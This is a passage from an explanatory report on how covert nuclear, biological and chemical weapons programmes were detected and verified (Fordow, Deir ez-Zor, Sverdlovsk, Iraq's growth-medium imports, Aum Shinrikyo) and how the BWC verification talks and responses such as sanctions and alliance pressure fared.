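Iran disclosed its next enrichment plant, Fordow, built inside a mountain near Qom, in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009. Baker cites a report that Iran sent the letter only after discovering that Western intelligence had found the site. Four days after the letter, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about the plant. Inspectors were in the tunnels about five weeks after the letter.

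### Syria and South Africa: the evidence that was left

Israel learned what Syria was building at Deir ez-Zor from photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Inspectors first visited the site in June 2008, nine months after Israel bombed it. By then Syria had removed the wreckage and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared.

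The agency could also question the government, which an intelligence service can't openly do. Syria said it had bought one suspicious material to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker recounts that the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. Exchanges like this removed innocent explanations one by one, though they did not locate the reactor. The agency did not reach its "very likely" verdict until 2011.

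The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* points out that outside intelligence services can also collect environmental samples, as inspectors do, at places the IAEA has no right to visit, and gives the Syrian reactor as an example. Such samples might convince the government that took them, but other governments would have to trust its word about where they came from.

In 1977, before South Africa joined the NPT, a Soviet satellite photographed its preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, whose own satellites confirmed the find. South Africa denied everything, abandoned the site and went on to build six bombs. Foreign governments strongly suspected a weapons programme from then on, but they did not know whether South Africa had any bombs, or how many.

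President F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's programme in 1989, and the country dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. For more than a year, IAEA inspectors checked its stock of highly enriched uranium without being told that much of it had been inside weapons. South Africa's declaration did not have to mention the bombs, because safeguards cover nuclear material and not a country's past. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. Inspectors then used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much uranium it should have produced, and concluded that this was consistent with the amount they could find. Other countries could get that assurance only because the government had decided to cooperate and its records and staff were still available. Satellites could not have provided it.

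### Iraq in 2003: the opposite error

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They based much of this judgement on Iraq's attempts to buy strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November after four years away. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council that they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of which they had never visited before. They had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Iraqi drawings, purchase records and interviews fitted the explanation that the tubes were for rockets, and the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. A separate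 UN team had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, though it said Iraq still had not accounted for some old material. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. Their own investigators searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The inspectors had been right, but it was not absurd to doubt them. They had also reported nothing wrong in the 1980s, when Iraq was enriching uranium a short walk away. In 2003, unlike in the 1980s, they could enter any building they liked. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, an article by the political scientist Alexander Bollfrass, offers another reason for the doubt: Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. The journalist Gareth Porter, a longstanding critic of American claims about Iran, blames a policy climate in Washington in which officials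 took it for granted that Iraq had active programmes. These explanations are compatible, because when a government is evasive and has a history of cheating, analysts will find it easy to believe what their superiors already think about it.

### How often are intelligence services right?

The Iraqi case is famous, so it may not be typical of intelligence errors. Bollfrass's archival study, summarised in Good Authority, compared American, British, and East and West German assessments of other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the German services were wrong about half the time. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

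Bollfrass also found that analysts did worse on large programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports. They did better where the IAEA had stricter inspection rights. He thinks this is because even inspectors who only check the records at declared plants make secret work harder to hide.

Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which way assessments err. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that he examined American assessments of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them. Montgomery thinks existing policy often distorted the analysis.

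Some of this disagreement comes from different ways of counting. Bollfrass gives the share of estimates that were correct, and many estimates may concern the same country. Montgomery counts countries, so a single period of overestimation can be enough to classify a country as overestimated. This difference could reconcile a 90% success rate with nine mistaken cases out of 16, but it does not easily explain a ratio of ten underestimates to one overestimate.

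At least one of Montgomery's nine now looks doubtful. In 2010 he said it was dubious that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme, as the Americans claimed. That November, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that its officials said held 2,000 centrifuges. A programme did exist, but the hall was new, so the American warnings of 2002 may have exaggerated how far the work had got.

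*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* gives a better sense of what these scores involve. Bollfrass compared formal assessments of India and Argentina, which American, British and West German agencies sent to their leaders between the 1960s and the 1980s, with what historians now know. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, but added that India could probably conceal preparations for a mere demonstration. In December 1973 it wrote that India might develop nuclear explosives for supposedly peaceful purposes. India set one off five months later. The committee had understood India's policy fairly well but never gave the promised warning. Bollfrass found that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race, and that more information about a government's intentions did not by itself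 make their assessments more accurate.

An agency can also judge a country correctly without knowing where its secret plant is. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied this problem for three years. In early 2014, more than a decade after Natanz was exposed, it reported that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities and covert operations were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

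### The programmes that nobody found

No one can calculate a detection rate from cases like those in the table, because they leave out programmes that stayed secret. Larger collections have the same gap. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants and marks those that states may have built in secret, but it can include only plants that somebody discovered. The average delay before detection also leaves out programmes that ended before outsiders noticed them, such as one that a state gave up after five years when outsiders would have needed ten to notice it.

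Probably few states have built nuclear weapons without being found out. Baker argues that states want these weapons mostly for deterrence and prestige, which work only if others know about them. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New governments also sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. Abandoned research is more likely to stay secret, because a government that never built a weapon may see no reason to disclose it. For example, the IAEA failed to notice that Yugoslavia was pursuing a bomb while under safeguards.

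In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's archive on the Amad Plan, a secret effort to design and build nuclear weapons that Iran wound down in 2003. The theft gave researchers a rare chance to compare Iran's own records with what foreigners had known. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Unknown Amad Sites Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* concludes that Western intelligence and the IAEA had not known about roughly half of the sites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank hostile to Iran's government, argues in a monograph (FDD 2019) that the papers contradict a 2007 American estimate that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. It reads them as showing that the work continued in a smaller, more scattered form.

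A hit rate of one in two may well overstate how easily secret sites are found. Several governments had scrutinised Iran for more than fifteen years, and a country that nobody suspected would get far less attention. But finding half of the sites was more than enough to expose the programme, because a state's opponents need to find only one important site and persuade others that it is real.

The dates also have an opposite bias, because governments sometimes know about a programme and keep quiet. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson show that the United States chose not to disclose some violations when it thought publicity would weaken the nonproliferation rules. One fear was that other states would respond by starting their own weapons programmes. So some of the delays in the table measure how long a programme stayed hidden from the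 public, even though intelligence agencies may have known about it for years.

No state has acquired a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the NPT; North Korea tested its first after announcing that it had left. This record counts in favour of safeguards, but it is based on few attempts. Baker cites a count of just seven members that pursued a bomb. If each had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the chance that all seven would fail would be (2/3)⁷, or about 6%, so the record does not rule out that safeguards are fairly unreliable. The Additional Protocol has an even shorter record. Iran is the only known case of a state that pursued a weapons programme while applying one, and the history of that case is disputed.

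Some states may also have little need to hide their work. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, points out in Asterisk that the NPT allows members to enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium for civilian purposes. A patient government can therefore get very close to a bomb in the open and do only the last steps in secret.

### What spies and inspectors each contributed

The IAEA has investigated real undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. By Baker's count, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips in three of them, and in Iraq it had extraordinary powers after the war. Its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four. North Korea is a partial exception, because inspectors discovered the false declaration there themselves but needed American help to find the waste.

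The main difficulty in finding undeclared stocks of bomb material is knowing where to look, according to the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). A hidden store needs few people and gives off little radiation detectable from a distance. The National Academies therefore consider information from an insider the surest way to find one. Intelligence services can recruit insiders, but the IAEA has no authority to try.

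Inspectors have been better at determining what a suspicious site is. They dated plutonium at Yongbyon and found enriched uranium under fresh paint in Tehran. They could also establish that a country no longer had a weapons programme, as they did in South Africa and, too late to matter, in Iraq. Intelligence agencies would struggle to do that, because when they see no sign of a programme, they cannot tell whether they are looking in the wrong place. Governments that distrusted American or Israeli intelligence could accept an international body's findings, but only if they believed its inspectors had seen enough.

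Intelligence gathering and international inspections improve each other, provided that secrets stay secret. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that governments often want to report violations but fear revealing how they found out. It examines intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and concludes that when the agency got better at protecting such information, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

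An accused state can't easily answer secret evidence that it isn't allowed to see. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes how member states asked the IAEA's director general to explain to the agency's board its new approach to evaluating whole countries. At the time, the agency was relying heavily on outside information about Iran. The few governments with good intelligence also choose what to pass on, and they have less reason to report a friend. The Additional Protocol is therefore significant because it helped the IAEA identify past undeclared experiments in South Korea and Egypt, both American partners, though the work was small and neither state was building a bomb at the time.

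## Why are secret biological weapons programmes harder to find?

Nuclear inspectors who got inside a suspicious building could usually work out what had happened there, because uranium and plutonium retain traces of how they were processed. Inspectors at a suspected biological weapons site would have much less to measure.

A secret biological weapons site can be small, perhaps a few rooms in an ordinary research institute, and its equipment has everyday uses. Vaccine makers, breweries and pesticide companies grow microbes in tanks too. In 1999 and 2000, a US Defense Department agency tested whether anyone would notice a small germ plant. It bought the equipment on the open market without attracting attention, assembled it in the Nevada desert and grew only harmless microbes.

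Nuclear safeguards are based on accounting for material, which hardly works for biological weapons. Making plutonium requires a reactor, but a laboratory can grow a new stock of bacteria from a vial that fits in a pocket. A state could therefore destroy its whole stock before inspectors arrived and replace it after they left. Because so little is needed to regrow a stock, nobody has managed to define a "significant quantity" for germs. Software is also easy to copy, which is one reason some people think AI is closer to biology than to nuclear technology.

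Many of the germs that armies have studied also occur in nature and in hospital laboratories, so finding one in a disease laboratory usually needs no explanation, unlike finding a particle of 20% enriched uranium at a plant that declared only 4% enrichment. Inspectors can still take samples, and genetic tests can often tell related strains apart.

The law also makes secret programmes harder to find, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Its support office has a staff of four, one of them in a temporary post, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

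Without inspectors, members can't settle whether accusations are true. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the US State Department raised concerns about work in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In April 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 suspect laboratories, but La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documented evidence. Russia had taken a similar complaint about laboratories in Ukraine to the UN Security Council in 2022, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten council members abstained.

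### The Soviet Union: a false story about meat

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other medical products. The secret weapons programme, which also included the army's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. American satellites photographed many of its buildings, but from above they could have been the medical facilities the Soviet government said they were.

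In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. American intelligence suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, and the United States publicly raised this suspicion in 1980. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American cities to present the contaminated-meat explanation in detail. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, found it plausible.

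Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had hidden their notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. After the Soviet Union broke up, Meselson took a team to the city to interview families and map where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. Most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran south from Compound 19. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Tainted meat would have caused cases wherever people ate it. Meselson's team published this evidence in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, and could not have collected it without free access to the city.

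Western governments learned how large the programme was from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the weapons work behind the network's civilian front. By then Biopreparat had existed for about 16 years, whereas the seven nuclear projects in the earlier table stayed hidden for about six years on average.

The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had an innocent explanation for nearly everything. But at one institute, a staff member let slip that colleagues were working with smallpox, which international rules allowed only two other laboratories to hold. His superiors promptly denied it.

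A Soviet team visited American sites in return that December. It included Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too. He saw no sign of one, resigned, and defected in 1992 to the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek. He gave the Americans a fuller account of the Soviet programme than Pasechnik could, although some specialists doubt parts of it.

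Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In early 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the secret programme had existed, and in April he banned such work by decree. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak.

That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their laboratories to one another, starting with non-military ones. Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, which the West most wanted to see, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. No foreign inspectors are known to have entered Russia's main military biological laboratories since. Russian officials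 later resumed denying that there had been an offensive programme.

Even after a president had confessed, the visits did not establish what Russia had kept. They may also have done some harm, because Pfizer's experience helped turn the American drug industry against inspections.

### Iraq: too much food for germs

In April 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had the same sweeping rights of access as the IAEA, which dealt with Iraq's nuclear work. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had done a little biological research with military uses but had made no biological weapons.

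Inspectors visited a remote complex called Al Hakam that autumn. Iraq said it made animal feed there. The widely spaced buildings and heavy security were odd for a feed factory, but the inspectors found no weapons and could not disprove the story.

UNSCOM's inspectors made progress in 1994 and 1995 by looking at Iraq's purchases. Biologists grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which hospitals use in small quantities to diagnose infections. With help from Israeli intelligence, UNSCOM obtained suppliers' records showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, though its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year.

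39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

Growth medium keeps for only a few years, and Iraq's had arrived in large drums that would be awkward for a hospital to use. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes. Iraq said that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake, that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed it after the war. This was possible, but Iraq had also bought other equipment that made sense together only as parts of a weapons programme. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used some of these purchases in such a programme.

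On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germ-warfare agents at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan in August, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a large collection of documents at a chicken farm. UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam the next year.

UNSCOM deserves most of the credit for the July admission, because it had made Iraq's story untenable before the defection. But this took UNSCOM more than four years in a defeated country, with powers that no ordinary treaty gives inspectors.

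Unexplained purchases were good evidence that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme, but poor evidence that it still had one. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991 and kept few records, and UNSCOM could not confirm this by accounting for the materials Iraq had bought. Some of the growth medium remained unexplained, and American officials were still citing such gaps as grounds for suspicion before the 2003 invasion. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stocks of the weapons.

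### Aum Shinrikyo: a sect that police left alone

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and decided to help bring it about. It had thousands of members, several trained scientists and a lot of money. From 1990 it tried to make biological weapons and to attack people in and around Tokyo with what it had made. These attempts failed, and nobody recognised them as attacks.

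In the summer of 1993, neighbours complained about a stench from the sect's building in eastern Tokyo. Local officials came to ask about it, and somebody collected a sample of fluid from outside the building. Years later, scientists found that the fluid contained a harmless kind of anthrax used to vaccinate animals. The officials had no reason to test for a weapon because they were responding to a complaint about a smell.

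The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it released some in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. That autumn they tested soil from near the sect's compound by Mount Fuji and found a chemical left behind when sarin breaks down. A newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. This warned the sect, which began hiding the evidence. Police planned a large raid for 22 March, but on 20 March sect members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

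Police therefore had physical evidence months before the attack. They hesitated partly because Japan gave registered religious groups strong protection, in response to the pre-war government's persecution of religions. Responsibility was also divided among regional police forces, and no Japanese law specifically banned producing sarin. A US Senate inquiry later found that American intelligence had almost entirely ignored the sect.

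Treaty inspectors would probably not have helped, because a sect like Aum that hides its laboratory from its own government won't declare it to inspectors. The Japanese police already had the power to search the compound. Some people conclude from Aum's failure with biological weapons that such weapons are very difficult for amateurs to make. Others point out that the sect kept trying for years and nobody stopped it, so its intended victims were safe only because it made mistakes.

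### Why the inspection treaty collapsed

After the Gulf War and the Soviet revelations, members of the convention began work on a protocol that would add verification. Negotiations started in 1995, and in the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have sent inspectors to a random selection of these sites to check the declarations, and could have investigated a suspected breach if a member asked and its council agreed.

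On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol, even if it were redrafted. The Bush administration did not think the protocol would catch anyone. A country that was cheating would not do its weapons work in a declared laboratory, and if it did, it could easily pass the work off as vaccine research. A clean inspection report would then mislead other countries.

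An example shows why this argument had merit. Suppose a country has 1,000 suitable sites and inspectors visit ten a year at random. If one site houses a secret programme, they have just under a 10% chance of visiting it within ten years, and even then they might mistake it for a vaccine laboratory.

Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments, replied that random visits were mainly meant to keep declarations honest, not to find weapons by themselves. If a state has to declare every site of a certain type, failing to declare one is a breach, even if nobody can prove what the site is for. That would make many cases easier for intelligence services to prove. Under such a rule, for example, Iraq would have had to declare and explain Al Hakam or be caught hiding it. This is a strong reply, but it depends on intelligence services knowing about the site.

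The American government also worried about trade secrets. A drug company may spend years developing a microbe or a way of growing it, and a foreign inspector could learn a lot from taking a sample or seeing the equipment. Defenders of the draft answered that companies could cover equipment and limit what inspectors saw, a practice called managed access. Chemical companies had raised similar fears about the chemical weapons treaty and ended up supporting it. Biotechnology companies had somewhat more reason to worry, though, because a competitor who obtained a sample could grow the product.

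The third American concern was that inspectors visiting biodefence laboratories might learn which germ attacks the United States could not stop. Critics thought the secrecy around biodefence was part of the problem, because defensive research can look much like weapons work and other governments might copy whatever they imagined the Americans were doing. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including the Nevada plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said all the projects were defensive, but the critics replied that Washington would be unlikely to accept that explanation from Iran.

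Critics also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the draft to protect companies and biodefence, and then rejected it as too weak. Other countries had helped to weaken it, and several wanted concessions on export controls, but none of them had blocked it outright. The remaining members could have adopted the protocol without the United States, but most saw little point in inspections that excluded the world's largest biotechnology industry. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year. The mandate still formally exists, and the BWC Working Group's draft report is worded to leave it unchanged.

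### The chemical treaty: real inspectors and an unused power

Chemical weapons present some of the same difficulties, since a pesticide factory can resemble a weapons plant, but governments gave the Chemical Weapons Convention a professional inspectorate. The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. In November 2026, the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero welcomed a return to 241 industrial inspections a year.

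When a member requests a challenge inspection, the OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block it by a three-quarters majority. The accused state can get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, though it may use managed access to protect secrets.

There is still no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection. In the same statement, the British government accused Russia of violating the convention by using banned chemicals in Ukraine. It called for the OPCW to identify those responsible but did not request a challenge inspection.

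Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused cleaned up before they arrived, the accused can claim that the inspection cleared it. The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. Members can instead ask for explanations, or for help in investigating an attack, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018. As with the IAEA's special inspections, the longer nobody uses the power, the more hostile the first request will seem.

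No government has requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, so a cheat has little reason to fear one, although the threat alone may still deter cheating, as some officials argue. Ordinary inspections have limits too. According to the British statement, inspectors saw 42 Syrian chemical munitions destroyed in August 2026, almost 13 years after Syria joined the treaty and promised to give up its whole arsenal.

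### What the UN Secretary-General can investigate

The UN can investigate biological weapons, but only after an alleged attack. Any member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. He has no permanent inspectors for this, so he relies on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. His teams investigated chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war in the 1980s and in Syria in 2013, but they have never investigated an alleged biological attack.

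This mechanism could not have exposed Biopreparat or Al Hakam, because it does not cover development or storage. It might have helped after Aum's attacks if anyone had noticed them.

In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked the Secretary-General to review the mechanism's rules. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, says in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that the core principles and procedures have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. The complaint is reasonable because genetic analysis has changed enormously since then, although experts revised the technical appendices in 2007. But Western governments suspect that Russia wants to limit the Secretary-General's freedom to act, and a General Assembly committee voted down an earlier Russian proposal in 2020.

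### Another attempt at verification

Members of the convention returned to the subject in December 2022, when their Ninth Review Conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*, Secretary-General António Guterres called the outcome "a glimmer of hope". The group could consider legally binding measures, including verification, but it had to decide everything by consensus. Members hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

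The draft report's main proposal on verification, as of October 2025, is to set up another working group. The group would develop inspections, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate accusations quickly, while protecting national security and trade secrets. The draft would also expand the convention's support office from four people to seven, partly to run two new schemes, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation between members.

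While the diplomats were drafting this, the United States seemed to change its position. On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant".

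Few details followed. The United States submitted no working paper, but in December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, spoke. CBW Events (2025) described his presence as a sign of high-level political attention. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that DiNanno's list of possible uses for AI included helping governments fill in their yearly reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might eventually support verification too, but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his closing remarks. The speakers avoided a question from someone at a non-governmental organisation about how anyone would check that such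 a system worked.

AI could plausibly help with detective work like UNSCOM's, such as comparing a country's purchases with its hospitals' needs. But UNSCOM's main difficulty was getting the suppliers' records, and AI can't compare records that governments and companies refuse to hand over. An accused state would also have to trust the AI's conclusions.

The working group missed its deadline that same month. Russia then blocked the agenda at the convention's annual meeting, which ended after one day. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes only modest progress in February 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August. This figure overstates the group's progress, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members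 accept the whole report, and the remaining paragraphs include the hardest ones.

Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, less than a year after Trump promised to lead the enforcement effort. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute over export controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might contribute to weapons.

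The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). The annual meeting that follows should set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, which would decide what to do with the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about December but that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

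Even if states reached agreement, the convention would have no inspectors for years. Under the 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, which CBW Events expects in 2032, although the chairman has suggested putting some of the other decisions into effect sooner. Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. That treaty bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would provide no grounds for inspecting a laboratory before an attack.

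## What has stopped weapons programmes once they were found?

A government that discovers another country's weapons programme can respond in many ways, from a private warning to an air raid. It helps to compare these responses by how long each delayed the programme, how it affected the country's will to continue, and how much outsiders knew about the programme afterwards. What outsiders know matters because a state may shut out inspectors after an attack, which may leave the attackers unable to tell whether they succeeded.

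The table gives a rough assessment of each case. Every estimate of delay is partly a guess about what the state would otherwise have done, and historians dispute several of the estimates.

| Response | Delay gained | Will to continue | Later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s–80s | Lasting, after repeated pressure | Faded slowly | Mostly good |
| Libya's deal, 2003 | Permanent, though a bomb was far off | Ended | Excellent |
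| North Korea's deal, 1994 | About eight years for plutonium | Survived | Good at Yongbyon, poor elsewhere |
| Iran's deal, 2015 | About three and a half years | Unclear | Very good until 2021 |
| Exposure of the Khan network, 2003–04 | Large in Libya, small elsewhere | Little direct effect | Much better |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Between almost none and two years | No sign of weakening | Little change |
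| Israel's raid on Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Probably stronger | Worse |
| Israel's raid on Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | No known new attempt | Worse for years |
| Attacks on Iran, 2025–26 | At least several months | No sign of weakening | Much worse |

### Pressure from an ally

In 1970 the United States told South Korea it would withdraw one of the two army divisions it kept there. President Park Chung-hee doubted the other would stay long and soon started a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials looked harder at such purchases. They threatened to hold up loans for a South Korean nuclear power station and warned that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976. Interest in a bomb revived when Jimmy Carter planned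 to withdraw the remaining ground troops, and the programme seems to have ended only around 1980, after Park's death.

Taiwan began its weapons programme after China's first nuclear test, in 1964, and bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 American officials made Taiwan promise not to reprocess spent fuel, but secret work later resumed. In January 1988 the CIA brought its informant Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, to the United States. American officials then confronted the Taiwanese government with what they knew, and it soon shut the reactor down. Nobody has since found signs of another attempt.

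Both governments had American protection when they started their weapons programmes, which counts against the common view that allies don't need their own bombs if a powerful friend promises to defend them. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that the promise may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. He tested this on West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. In his account, an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its protector will come, so it wants both a guarantee and a bomb. It gives up the bomb if it depends heavily on the protector's army and the protector threatens to leave but promises to stay if the ally complies.

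In *Article Review 50*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2016) repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He finds the West German evidence convincing, but thinks Gerzhoy's theory leaves it unclear how many troops or what other promises would reassure an ally. He also asks why allies start programmes at all if they can expect American pressure. For West Germany, he answers that the United States did not have a reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

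Alexander Lanoszka, another political scientist, gives threats less credit in his book *Atomic Assurance*, which examines West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail and five other American allies more briefly. A summary by HCSS, a Dutch research institute, says he found that American coercion mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States did more to halt a programme. The two views overlap, because American officials were using economic reliance to coerce South Korea when they threatened its reactor loans.

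Pressure from an ally does well on all three tests. It can last for decades, and it lets the two governments stay in contact, so the stronger one can keep checking. South Korea's undeclared experiments after 1980 were small, and its government reported them to the IAEA in 2004.

But the protector has to care enough to follow through. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States restored the aid because it wanted Pakistan's help in arming the Afghan resistance. It did not cut off aid again until 1990, by which time Pakistan could build a bomb.

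### Sanctions and the states that never started

Economic sanctions have a poor reputation for stopping nuclear programmes. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible, sanctions had not halted programmes already under way, but the threat of them had deterred other states from starting. The paper draws on statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

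For example, suppose twenty governments are tempted to seek a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and decide not to risk sanctions. The other five hardly trade with it, so they go ahead and ignore the sanctions that follow. A researcher who studied only the states under sanctions would find a success rate of zero, although the threat of sanctions had stopped three-quarters of the governments.

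The timing fits Miller's argument. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. But more states joined the NPT in the same years and exporters became stricter about what they sold, which may also explain the decline. Miller's stronger evidence is that the states most dependent on the United States were the least likely to start a programme.

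Sanctions are unlikely to stop a programme that has already been discovered, because a government that started despite the threat can probably bear them. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, identifies an exception. A credible threat can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. Taiwan is one of his examples.

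### Deals: Libya, North Korea and Iran

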